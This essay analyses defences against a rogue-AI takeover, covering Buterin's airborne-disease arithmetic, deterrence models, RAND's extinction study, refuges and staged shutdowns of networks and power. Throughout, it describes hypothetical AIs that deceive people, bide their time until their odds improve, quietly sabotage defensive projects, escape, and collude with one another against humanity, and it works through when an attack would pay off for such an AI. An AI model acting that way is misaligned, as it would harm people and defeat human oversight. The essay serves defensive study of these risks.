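AI 2027 sets the plague in 2030, but says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. A defence that only stopped the plague would leave billions of people alive but powerless, which is also a total failure. To change the outcome, the defences would have to keep some power in human hands, or discourage the AI from attacking while people still had some.

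### Eighteen times fewer infections

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the plague would probably not work as cleanly as the scenario describes. He leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive that soon. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences barely improve, even though the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps, sensors and filters in buildings.

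Buterin proposes three kinds of defence and guesses how far each would cut the spread of an airborne disease:

- Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light clean the air, which divides transmission by 4.
- Sensors tell people within hours that they carry an infection, so that they can quarantine, which divides it by 3.
- Treatments that strengthen the immune system in the nose and lungs divide it by 1.5.

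Multiplying these factors gives 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Buterin gives a range of "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

Measles is a good test because few diseases spread more easily. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If defences push that number below 1, the outbreak dies out. R0 for measles is usually put at 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, so measles would die out or only just keep going. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so it would continue to spread. The claim about measles therefore holds near the top of Buterin's range but not at the bottom.

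The usual range is rough. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of measles to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries. Its estimates range from 0.93 to 147. Three quarters are below 12, and 12.2 percent are above 18, so a factor of 18 would have been enough in almost nine settings out of ten. In the surveys made since 2001, the typical estimate was only about 5, for which even a factor of 10 would be enough. But *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* puts the number for that 2025 outbreak at about 30 with a simple model and about 75 with a more detailed one. These figures depend heavily on how many residents were already immune. If 92 percent were immune, the simple model gives about 20, which is still slightly too high for a factor of 18 to stop the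 outbreak.

Defences that fail to stop an outbreak can still reduce the number of people who catch the disease. In the simplest textbook model, where everybody mixes with everybody and nobody starts out immune, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease solves the equation z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the reproduction number with the defences in place. The table applies this equation to a new disease that spreads like measles.

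| Defences that work | Factor | R, and share infected, if R0 is 12 | R, and share infected, if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12, nearly 100% | 18, nearly 100% |
| Cleaner air only | 4 | 3, 94% | 4.5, 99% |
| Cleaner air and stronger immunity | 6 | 2, 80% | 3, 94% |
| Low end of Buterin's range | 10 | 1.2, 31% | 1.8, 73% |
| All three | 18 | 0.67, dies out | 1, barely spreads |

If defences cut transmission by a factor of 10, between a quarter and two thirds of humanity would escape infection. The disease would also spread more slowly. If each round of infections takes two weeks, an outbreak with an R of 18 grows from a thousand new cases per round to a million in about five weeks, while one with an R of 1.8 takes more than five months. People could use that time to find a treatment or to stay at home.

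### What the arithmetic leaves out

A superintelligence would design its weapon with air filters in mind, whereas measles did not evolve to get past them. It would also have no reason to stop at measles's R0 of 18. The pathogens in *AI 2027* spread unnoticed, so people would not know to quarantine. That removes the factor of 3 for detection and reduces the product to 6. An attack that did not travel through the air would also avoid the factor of 4.

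Buterin expects to catch a hidden weapon by continuously sequencing genetic material in the environment and raising an alarm at any new virus, even if nobody feels ill. That could work even against a germ nobody predicted. But the alarm has to go off before most people are infected, somebody has to believe it, and the sensor data has to be trustworthy. He admits that his biological defences don't cover the scenario's mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks drones could not bring such a sudden victory and that it is easier to see how to defend against them.

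How widely a defence is installed matters as much as how well it works. Suppose clean air cuts infections to a quarter wherever it is installed, but half of all infections happen elsewhere. Total infections then fall to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 of their previous level, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined reduction from all three defences drops from a factor of 18 to 7.2.

Air is also the factor that researchers have begun to test in ordinary buildings, and so far the effect looks much smaller than 4. In the randomised trial *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, ultraviolet appliances in the shared spaces of care homes made no significant difference within single study cycles. Over the whole trial, they were associated with 12.2 percent fewer respiratory infections, a reduction by a factor of about 1.14. This figure can't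 fairly replace the 4 in Buterin's formula, because the trial measured infections rather than transmission and residents also encounter viruses outside the shared spaces. If it could, the product would be about 5.

Better evidence is coming, but slowly. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, the plan for a French trial, describes 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Every device is switched on, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, and the homes swap between real and dummy lamps from one winter to the next. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Danish trial of a different ultraviolet lamp, also in 12 homes. Ten homes had no lamps, one had lamps in the common rooms, and one had them in the residents'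 rooms as well. With only one home for each lamp arrangement, it is hard to tell the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. The affiliations on the paper include UV Medico, which sells such lamps.

Trials of this size, six years after a pandemic began, fit Yudkowsky's complaint in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that people seldom build defences before they need them. Another commenter there, Viliam, guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people would have prepared by the time of the attack, and that the AI would keep a list of them. Both remarks count against a plan that relies on people buying their own protection, but less against building codes, which would put cleaner air in every new school and office whether or not the occupants worry about AI.

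### Three conditions, and the problem of persuasion

Hardware is only part of Buterin's argument. He says that his defences can protect more than a small community of hobbyists only if three conditions hold:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

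Buterin thinks governments could all come to depend on one supplier for physical security, such as the American data company Palantir, or could choose locally developed and open-source systems. He is more optimistic than most security experts about protecting defences from hacking, because he expects AI tools to find software flaws before attackers can use them.

To meet the third condition, Buterin wants a less uniform media landscape, in which no single channel reaches everybody, and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their owners' interests. An early example of such an assistant is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for scams and rumours. Buterin wants people who face a superhuman persuader to have the help of an AI only slightly weaker than the persuader, because he does not expect them to resist it alone. He concedes that getting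 such assistants to everyone in a few years would be very hard, but says it may be enough if politicians, civil servants and key programmers have them.

Kokotajlo replies in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that nobody in the race ending could supply such an assistant. OpenBrain never learns to make AIs loyal to anyone. The Chinese systems are nearly as capable but equally misaligned, and American leaders would not and should not trust an adviser built in China. Smaller companies might learn to align a human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's systems might be undermining them with regulation and distractions.

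The persuasion in *AI 2027* is also less exotic than Buterin's reply suggests. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that an AI could talk anybody into anything. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives better advice than its human competitors, and *AI 2027* holds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. An app that looks for lies would find few in advice that is mostly true and useful. An official would need to know whose goals the advice serves in the long run, which is the alignment problem again.

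### A war in place of a massacre

Kokotajlo thinks that even if all three conditions held, they would only prevent the sudden massacre. In his example, France has a power grid and networks that no superintelligence can hack, but it still has to beat Consensus-1's army of robots and drones, built in factories in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, considers whether several independent AI systems might run different parts of the American military, so that no single one commands it all. He likes the idea but fears that all of them could be misaligned.

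Kokotajlo does expect real events to be "a lot less... clean" than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had to keep short and simple. He can imagine a messy war instead, but he still thinks humanity would probably lose it, because the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position.

This concession matters more for resilience than it may seem. The AI would probably win a war, but it might lose, and people could surrender, hide, bargain or switch things off while the war went on. They could do none of that if nearly everyone died at once. Filters and sensors that turn a massacre into a war therefore raise the conversion chance, though how much depends on the war, since air filters do little against an army.

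### Deterrence

Buterin argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position may decide not to attack if the attack is likely to fail even partially. He does not claim that people would win such a war, and says that a full biological attack by an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever they do.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Let W be the value to the AI of a complete victory, F the value of an attack that fails, and S the value of keeping the position it has. Attacking is worth it only if the chance of victory p is high enough:

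p > (S − F) / (W − F)

Suppose the AI values a successful attack at 100 (W), a failed attack at 0 (F) because people would then destroy it, and not attacking at 90 (S) because it already runs most of the economy. It should then attack only if its chance of victory is above 90 percent. If defences lower that chance from 99 to 85 percent, the AI does not attack. Defences that would defeat only 15 attacks in 100 can therefore prevent all of them, as long as the AI knows about the defences and judges them correctly.

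But F may be 80 rather than 0 if Kokotajlo is right that the AI would probably win the messy war that follows a failed first strike. The threshold would then drop to 50 percent, and an AI with an 85 percent chance of a clean victory would attack.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that resilience can help here by making failure worse for the AI. It proposes cutting a rogue AI off from networks, data centres and, in the worst case, power. This threat deters only if it is credible, and a government that expects millions of its citizens to starve during a blackout may hesitate to carry it out. Food stocks and backup power make the shutdown survivable, so leaders are more likely to order it and an AI has more reason to expect that they will. In this account, food stocks can help deter a superintelligence even though they don't directly obstruct it.

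Deterrence is least effective against an AI with little to lose, such as the model due for replacement in Toby Ord's argument. If S is 5 and F is 0, any chance of victory above 5 percent makes an attack worthwhile. Gruetzemacher accepts that such an AI may take significant risks, especially if resilience has already removed the easiest ways to win. He expects this to happen when containment has delayed a total loss of control but hasn't stopped the AI's efforts.

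### Waiting for better odds

An AI that thinks its chances are too low can also wait, as happens in *AI 2027*. At the end of 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gathers influence within the political system instead. Consensus-1 later waits unusually long because each month gives it more power and a better chance of success. Deterrence works for two and a half years in this story, while people grow more confident that the AI is friendly.

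Waiting can lower an AI's chance of victory. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance if it attacks today and an 82 percent chance if it attacks next month, but there is a 1 percent chance that people discover its plans before then and stop it. Waiting gives it a 0.99 × 82, or about 81, percent chance, so it waits. If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, waiting gives it about 78 percent, so it attacks now. A competent rival or a plan to replace the AI also makes waiting riskier.

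Defences and oversight therefore have to work together. Filters alone may only make the AI wait until it finds a way around them, while inspections alone may lead it to attack sooner, though at worse odds. With both, the AI would have poor odds now and no good prospect of better ones later, so it might bargain instead. Consensus-1 faces neither filters nor inspections. It has no rival, and by 2029 the AIs have captured the institutions that might have exposed it, so filters that appeared only in 2030 would probably have delayed the attack without preventing it.

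### Defences built by the attacker

Abram Demski, an AI researcher who comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, makes two objections. The first resembles Yudkowsky's point about routes that nobody foresees. Demski argues that refuting the plague in one story proves little, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method. This objection is fair within limits, since Buterin's figures can show only that one well-known method is less reliable than it looks, not that people would survive an unknown one.

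Demski's second objection is stronger. In the scenario, AIs would develop all the defensive technology, and the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a device really threatened the takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Kokotajlo agrees. The wearable devices Buterin imagines, which would print and inject medicine against any new infection, would come from OpenBrain's AIs or their offshoots, because OpenBrain would have bought, merged with or crushed its competitors during 2028.

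Tom Davidson, a researcher who debates this with Kokotajlo at length, asks whether an AI could sabotage the defences without being detected. He suggests a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts independently list their own 50. If the experts find an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train the AI not to withhold ideas. Davidson doubts that a company in OpenBrain's position would go to this much trouble, and he thinks the test might not help even if it did.

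Kokotajlo answers that the AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. He compares this to OpenAI today, where he expects that if outside experts listed ten reforms to keep the company from gathering too much power, it would be carrying out none of them. Some people would find that sinister and others would call it an ordinary difference of opinion, so nothing would happen. OpenBrain's employees would likewise fail to agree on whether their AI was malicious or merely had other priorities.

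Finnveden thinks the comparison with a few campaigners complaining about OpenAI fails if everybody at OpenBrain wants the defences. That would be more like the American government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which he thinks would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts this. He had pictured a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about China and terrorists, with only a few lower-level employees suspicious of it.

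If sabotage is the main danger, a defence's value depends heavily on when people buy it and how easily they can check it. A fan that pushes air through a filter contains little that an AI could secretly sabotage, and anyone with a particle counter can see whether it works. If a school installed it in 2026, no superintelligence helped design it. A worldwide network of virus sensors is harder to check because it depends on software and on whoever interprets the alarms, and an AI-designed immune treatment is harder still. Of Buterin's three factors, only the factor of 4 for cleaner air looks fairly safe from sabotage. In the simple model, cleaner air alone would still leave 94 to 99 percent of people infected by a new disease as infectious as measles.

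### Close rivals and deals

Sabotage would be much harder if an independent, trustworthy AI were nearly as good as the leading AI. Buterin therefore worries less about open-source AI than about a single company or country getting far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that putting one AI in charge of the world should not be the plan, even if its makers believe it is aligned, and that a friendly rival could prepare countermeasures quickly enough to block any particular strategy.

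They differ on how close the rival must be. Kokotajlo fears that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, because the leader could undermine its defences or think of a strategy it had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the front, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of alignment to take more than three months. Davidson thinks six months might be fine, since taking over and building physical defences would both take years. If he is right, a world where only one of several companies solves alignment is much safer than it seems, and merging all the companies into a single project would be a mistake.

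Having several AIs does not help if they side with one another. Finnveden expects misaligned superintelligences to cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asks why one of them would not join the humans and report the others, since people can make offers openly and back them with courts and contracts, while an AI planning to break every law gives its partners little reason to trust its promises. Finnveden replies that people probably won't credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, and that once AIs are capable enough, people could no longer judge which one was telling the truth. He thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that people would make such offers, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson grants that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to strike useful deals and that humans might not be, but notes that only a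 few people need to make an offer.

Kokotajlo challenged both Buterin and Davidson to write a scenario in which their ideas work. His own group, AI Futures, has since published a scenario with closer competitors, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds an AI, Elara-3, that really is on humanity's side. Agent-4 escapes, joins forces with the leading Chinese AI, as Finnveden would predict, and gains control of weapons in many countries. Late in 2027 the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at 10 percent. They can't improve it by waiting, because the United States has more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 much stronger than them.

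So they try to start a world war. When the United States refuses to escalate, they bargain with Elara-3 instead. Humanity survives and keeps the Earth, but the two misaligned AIs receive three quarters of the rest of the universe. The scenario's main writer is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. He thinks Agent-4 and its ally would have won with more time, since they could have exploited any field where attack is easier than defence. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too hopeful, although similar things often happen in the war games his group runs.

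In this outcome, the misaligned AIs stand to lose by waiting because they have a strong rival. A treaty then keeps the peace, and filters play no part. At first, inspectors enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. Later they rely on tamper-resistant devices that show what each server is doing. According to a note to the scenario, these checks work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

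## Whether an AI could kill everyone, and what shelters would save

In *AI 2027*, drones kill the few people who survive the plague. Killing everyone may be much harder in reality. If so, shelters and remote settlements could matter even after a successful attack. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) studied how hard it would be in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

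Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died.

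Because of the word "conclusively", a scenario with one doubtful step does not disprove the hypothesis. Failing to disprove it would therefore not show that people are safe.

### Three routes to extinction

The RAND team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet.

Nine countries own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer expects that some people would survive and could rebuild. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

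Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, the forecasting tournament's definition of extinction, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of people. Vermeer nevertheless thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, because the AI would have to find another way to kill them. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, an article in The Sociable, quotes the report's conclusion about pathogens that "we cannot rule out the possibility."

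Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases weighing less than the world's annual plastic production could leave no habitable place on Earth. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what an AI would contribute. No shelter holds enough food for its occupants to outlast such gases, but inspectors might notice production on that scale long before it became deadly.

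The hypothesis therefore held up less well than a reader of the magazine article might assume. Two of the three routes may lead to extinction, and according to the report, an attacker could combine methods, so no single one would have to kill everyone. Even if enough people survived to continue the species, they might die out later because they would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

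### What the AI would need

According to the RAND team, an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.

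Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. But he says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out.

The list suggests where resilience investments could help. Hardening the computers that run laboratories and factories makes physical control more difficult for an AI, and monitoring does the same for deception, but neither changes what the AI is trying to achieve.

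Today's AI systems need people to maintain their infrastructure, which is a serious obstacle to killing everyone. The report argues that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need staff, fuel and spare parts, so an AI that started a global plague too early would probably destroy itself as well. The obstacle shrinks as robots take over more of this work, which is one reason an AI might wait. Some resilience investments could also shrink it, because a data centre that can generate its own power and run for years without technicians could keep a rogue AI running too.

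A superintelligence with a robot economy would have all four capabilities, so the list gives little reassurance in that case. If a weaker system lacked any one of them, its attempt to kill everyone could leave survivors.

In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. He supports AI safety research because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms. But he opposes halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits and he considers the catastrophe highly uncertain.

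### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied to the report the month after it came out, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that those who seize power seldom kill all the people they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's population. At the same rate, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths.

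The Dutch example makes conquest look easier than it was. The Germans were already winning on the ground, and the figure leaves out the soldiers who died in the days before the bombing. More importantly, the Dutch government continued in exile in London, and the Dutch got their country back in 1945 because other countries defeated Germany. If an AI controlled every country, a government would have no place of exile and no allies to free its country. The example shows that an invader can gain control without killing most people, but not that the control will last.

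The Observatory argues that control matters so much because it gives an AI time. An AI with lasting control would not need to kill everyone in one campaign and could take any number of centuries. Suppose people under its rule faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. They would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but only about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the AI's goals included keeping people alive, it could hold the yearly risk close to zero. Either way, their survival would depend mostly on the AI's goals, and being numerous and spread out would no longer help them much.

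One reader complains in the comments that the Observatory has unfairly changed the question, since RAND deliberately studied only extinction. The reader describes the study correctly, and nothing about Rotterdam shows that nuclear weapons could kill everyone. But Vermeer also uses the study to argue against halting AI development, and studying only extinction is not enough to support that argument. Permanent control by an AI is also a total failure, and the study does not show that it would be hard to bring about.

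An AI that seeks control also needs fewer of RAND's four capabilities. It does not need the objective of killing everyone, and it can keep human technicians alive to maintain its machines. It still needs persuasion and access to physical systems, but both are probably easier to acquire than a robot workforce. The Observatory suggests that such an AI could hire people with stolen money and use the media to persuade others not to resist.

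Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Someone who reads that killing everyone is very hard may wrongly conclude that causing doom in the wider sense is very hard too.

The distinction shifts much of the value of resilience investments from shelters to ordinary infrastructure. The Dutch surrendered because they saw no point in further resistance. A country with working power, food and a chain of command has more reason to resist, and can resist for longer, than one where everything fails in the first week. That could matter against an attacker of roughly human strength, but a much stronger one would presumably win anyway or persuade people not to fight.

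The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to the three routes RAND chose. This is Yudkowsky's point about plans that nobody foresees. A commenter replies that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools, and asks for an example of a fourth route. The Observatory concedes that calculations would do little to prove or disprove such speculative scenarios.

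Even people who take AI takeover seriously disagree about how many people it would kill. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects large fractions of humanity to die but thinks extinction is unlikely. He calls the subject very speculative and doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do. That position makes more sense for somebody trying to prevent a takeover, which would be a disaster either way, than for somebody deciding whether to build a shelter.

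### A refuge for 150 people

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, makes one of the most detailed proposals for a last layer of protection. He borrows the idea of safety barriers from engineering. A medieval fortress had a moat, high walls, soldiers with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out, so that the failure of one barrier did not cause the next to fail. Because systems can fail in unpredictable ways, engineers also add barriers that do not depend on knowing the cause. Jebari proposes isolated underground refuges as such a barrier for humanity, since they could help against disasters nobody has thought of.

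Each refuge would house about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40, with equal numbers of women and men because an uneven ratio might cause conflict. Countries would choose residents by lot, much as courts choose jurors. Every year or so, new residents would replace them after several weeks in quarantine. Each refuge would always be occupied, because people who fled there after a plague began might bring it with them.

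The residents would need supplies for at least a few decades. They would grow vegetables without soil and raise fish. A small nuclear reactor that could run for 30 years without refuelling would supply power. The refuge would also hold tools and manuals for restarting industry, since earlier generations have used up most of the coal and oil that is easy to reach.

Jebari compares the cost of a refuge to that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would be far cheaper than a colony of 80 people on the Moon, which he estimates would cost $700 billion plus $150 billion a year.

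The design suits plagues and nuclear wars better than a hostile AI. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but a refuge that replaces 150 residents every year would have 1,500 former residents after a decade, not counting builders and suppliers. He also suggests that the doors might lock automatically after a signal such as a stock market crash, but an AI might be able to cause or conceal that signal. The reactor would also give off heat constantly. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are optimistic about refuges in general and suggest building them near running groundwater or in ice to carry heat away, but the warm water might still reveal the refuge.

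### Submarines, Swiss bunkers and isolated peoples

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that refuges would add little to what already exists. By one account he cites, Switzerland's communal bunkers could hold all 7.6 million people then living there and a million more, with food for four and a half months. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each with a crew of over 100 that could stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern industry and with little exposure to outside diseases. These figures are over a decade old, but Jebari's 150 people are few compared with the groups that already live apart or could do so at short notice.

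According to Beckstead, a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when others could not. Many disasters do not meet all three conditions. He counts earthquakes and hurricanes as "underkill", because plenty of people outside would survive and rebuild. He counts runaway AI, along with alien invasion, as "overkill", because such a powerful hostile force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

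An engineered plague comes closest to passing all the tests. Isolated peoples might survive it too, but Beckstead thinks they might be less likely than people in a well-stocked refuge to rebuild an industrial civilisation. He also sees some promise in refuges if society or food production collapses. They would hold only a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but their residents would be better organised than the scattered survivors outside. Even so, he guesses that money would do more good in biosecurity, spreading useful skills and supplies, or testing ways to scale up food production after a disaster.

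RAND's work strengthens this argument. If people are so dispersed that even a 99.99 percent lethal plague leaves 800,000 of them, the 150 in a refuge are unlikely to be the only ones who can rebuild. But an AI strong enough to find and kill those 800,000 can probably find the refuge too. A refuge is therefore decisive only if the AI leaves too few people elsewhere to rebuild and fails to reach those inside.

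That middle may be narrow. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back. He thinks people are unlikely to stand by while an AI's industry kills them by accident, because they would have to lose all their power almost instantly. If he is right, few takeovers would leave scattered survivors whom a refuge could lead.

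### An opponent that can search, and build

A hostile AI is an agency risk, meaning that it can deliberately pursue survivors, and this undermines shelters in particular. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, it can look for heat, supply routes and radio signals, read old construction plans, and return a year later. Remote, secret shelters would still take time to find, and an AI with few robots might be unable to search every cave and island. Such shelters offer much less protection against an AI that controls the world's satellites and factories and has no deadline.

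Some forecasters reply that an AI would have no reason to search for survivors, because a few thousand people in the Arctic would be no threat. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* answers that the AI's industry could kill them anyway. An AI in uncontested control might cover the land with factories and power plants, capture most of the Sun's light, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

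By a rough calculation, heat from an AI's industry could alone become deadly within decades. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the industry started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year, after 13 years it would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. With a doubling every five years, reaching that point would take 65 years. The surface would become uninhabitable sooner in either case. Jebari's refuge might outlast a plague, but its residents would run out of supplies while the planet was still getting hotter. An underground refuge would also lose the cool surroundings it needs to shed its own heat.

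The growth rates are invented, and an AI might move its industry into space before it overheated the Earth. The calculation also assumes that nobody stops the AI early, which Levin doubts.

### When survivors could rebuild

A shelter can turn a total failure into a partial one only if some people survive the attack and later regain power. They could do this if the AI is gone or crippled by the time they come out.

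The attack itself could cause that if it kills the people who keep the machines running. RAND's argument about infrastructure makes this quite plausible for any AI that strikes before robots can replace human workers. An AI that understood its dependence on workers would be less likely to strike so early, though it might misjudge how much it could do without them. The Observatory thinks that generally capable robots may not be far off, so shelters could lose this advantage within years.

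People might also stop the AI after it has released a plague but before it has gained lasting control. AISafety.info lists this among the ways humanity could survive, without saying how likely it is. RAND's list of requirements gives some reason to take it seriously, because an AI that lacks any one of the four capabilities would fail to cause extinction. It could still kill billions before it failed. Such failed attempts are the best argument for a last layer, because the survivors would be in something like Beckstead's collapsed society, where food stocks, practical skills and an organised group could determine whether they recover or slowly decline.

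An indifferent AI is less promising for recovery than it sounds. Forecasters think it might ignore people in remote places, but AISafety.info adds that this holds only if they don't start rebuilding civilisation. Jebari's refuge contains tools and manuals for rebuilding. Its residents could live quietly while the AI's industry left the planet habitable, but trying to regain control would give the AI a reason to notice them. The same problem arises if the AI cares slightly about people, perhaps because of a deal, which AISafety.info mentions only as a "maybe". Greenblatt's view that extinction is unlikely makes this kind of survival more believable, though that outcome would still count as a total failure.

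If an AI attack kills nearly everyone, a purpose-built refuge changes the outcome only if the AI then stops working, the refuge survives, and nobody outside it could have rebuilt. With made-up chances of 30, 50 and 5 percent for these conditions, the refuge has a 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.75 percent, chance of changing the outcome. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might consider that worth $20 billion. If the attacker is a superintelligence with only a 1 percent chance of breaking down afterwards, the figure falls to 0.025 percent, and lower still if the AI looks for the refuge. Spreading food and skills among the people outside can help without requiring that nobody else could rebuild, which supports Beckstead's preference for such measures.

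Disaster could also come from the response to an AI. If governments cut power across whole continents and the rogue system stopped working, the survivors would face hunger and disease but no enemy searching for them. AISafety.info's list does not include this case, and how likely it is depends on whether leaders would give such an order. A refuge for 150 would hardly matter, because billions of people would still be alive at first. Their survival would depend on stored food, water pumps that work without the grid, and the kind of plans for a world without electricity that Denkenberger and colleagues priced at about $40 million.

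## Shutting down networks and power to stop a rogue AI

Every AI system runs on chips that need electricity, and for now people run the power stations. A system stops when its machines stop, however clever it is, so an emergency shutdown is one of the few defences that do not obviously get weaker as the attacker gets smarter. But hospitals, water companies and food distributors use the same grid and networks, so a government that cut off a rogue AI could kill a great many of the people it was trying to protect.

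In May 2026, Gruetzemacher published a framework for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI. It covers what people could do after confirming a loss of control and what they should buy beforehand, but not how they would notice or confirm one.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. It covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. These two outcomes roughly correspond to partial and total failure. If regaining control would be extremely costly, people need a plan for doing it. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and only earlier investments can help, by making control possible to regain, even if at extreme cost. The conversion chance is the probability that they do so.

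He then divides the costly incidents by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately works against people. Control can also be lost by accident, without any AI trying to take over. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money too quickly for people to step in.

Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A hostile AI adapts, so Gruetzemacher wants a ladder of deliberate steps against it. Each step stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity:

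| Class | Against a hostile AI | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating single systems, using other AIs against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast an AI may act, human approval |
| 1 | Cutting networks, closing data centres, disabling robots | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a country |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in many countries at once |

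A Class 0 response closes at most one data centre. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing only two or three, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further. As a rule of thumb, a class of response is justified only if the incident threatens at least as much damage as the response would cause. Class 2 would probably harm billions of people by interrupting supplies of medicine, food and water, so he reserves it for cases where humanity is about to be completely disempowered.

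Resilience has two uses in this framework. The first is to keep containment possible, so people can still cut a rogue AI off from the computers, networks, power and machines it needs. For instance, robots could be built to stop working unless a system under human control regularly renewed their permission, and large power plants could keep a physical off switch that hackers cannot disable. The second is to make the harm from containment bearable.

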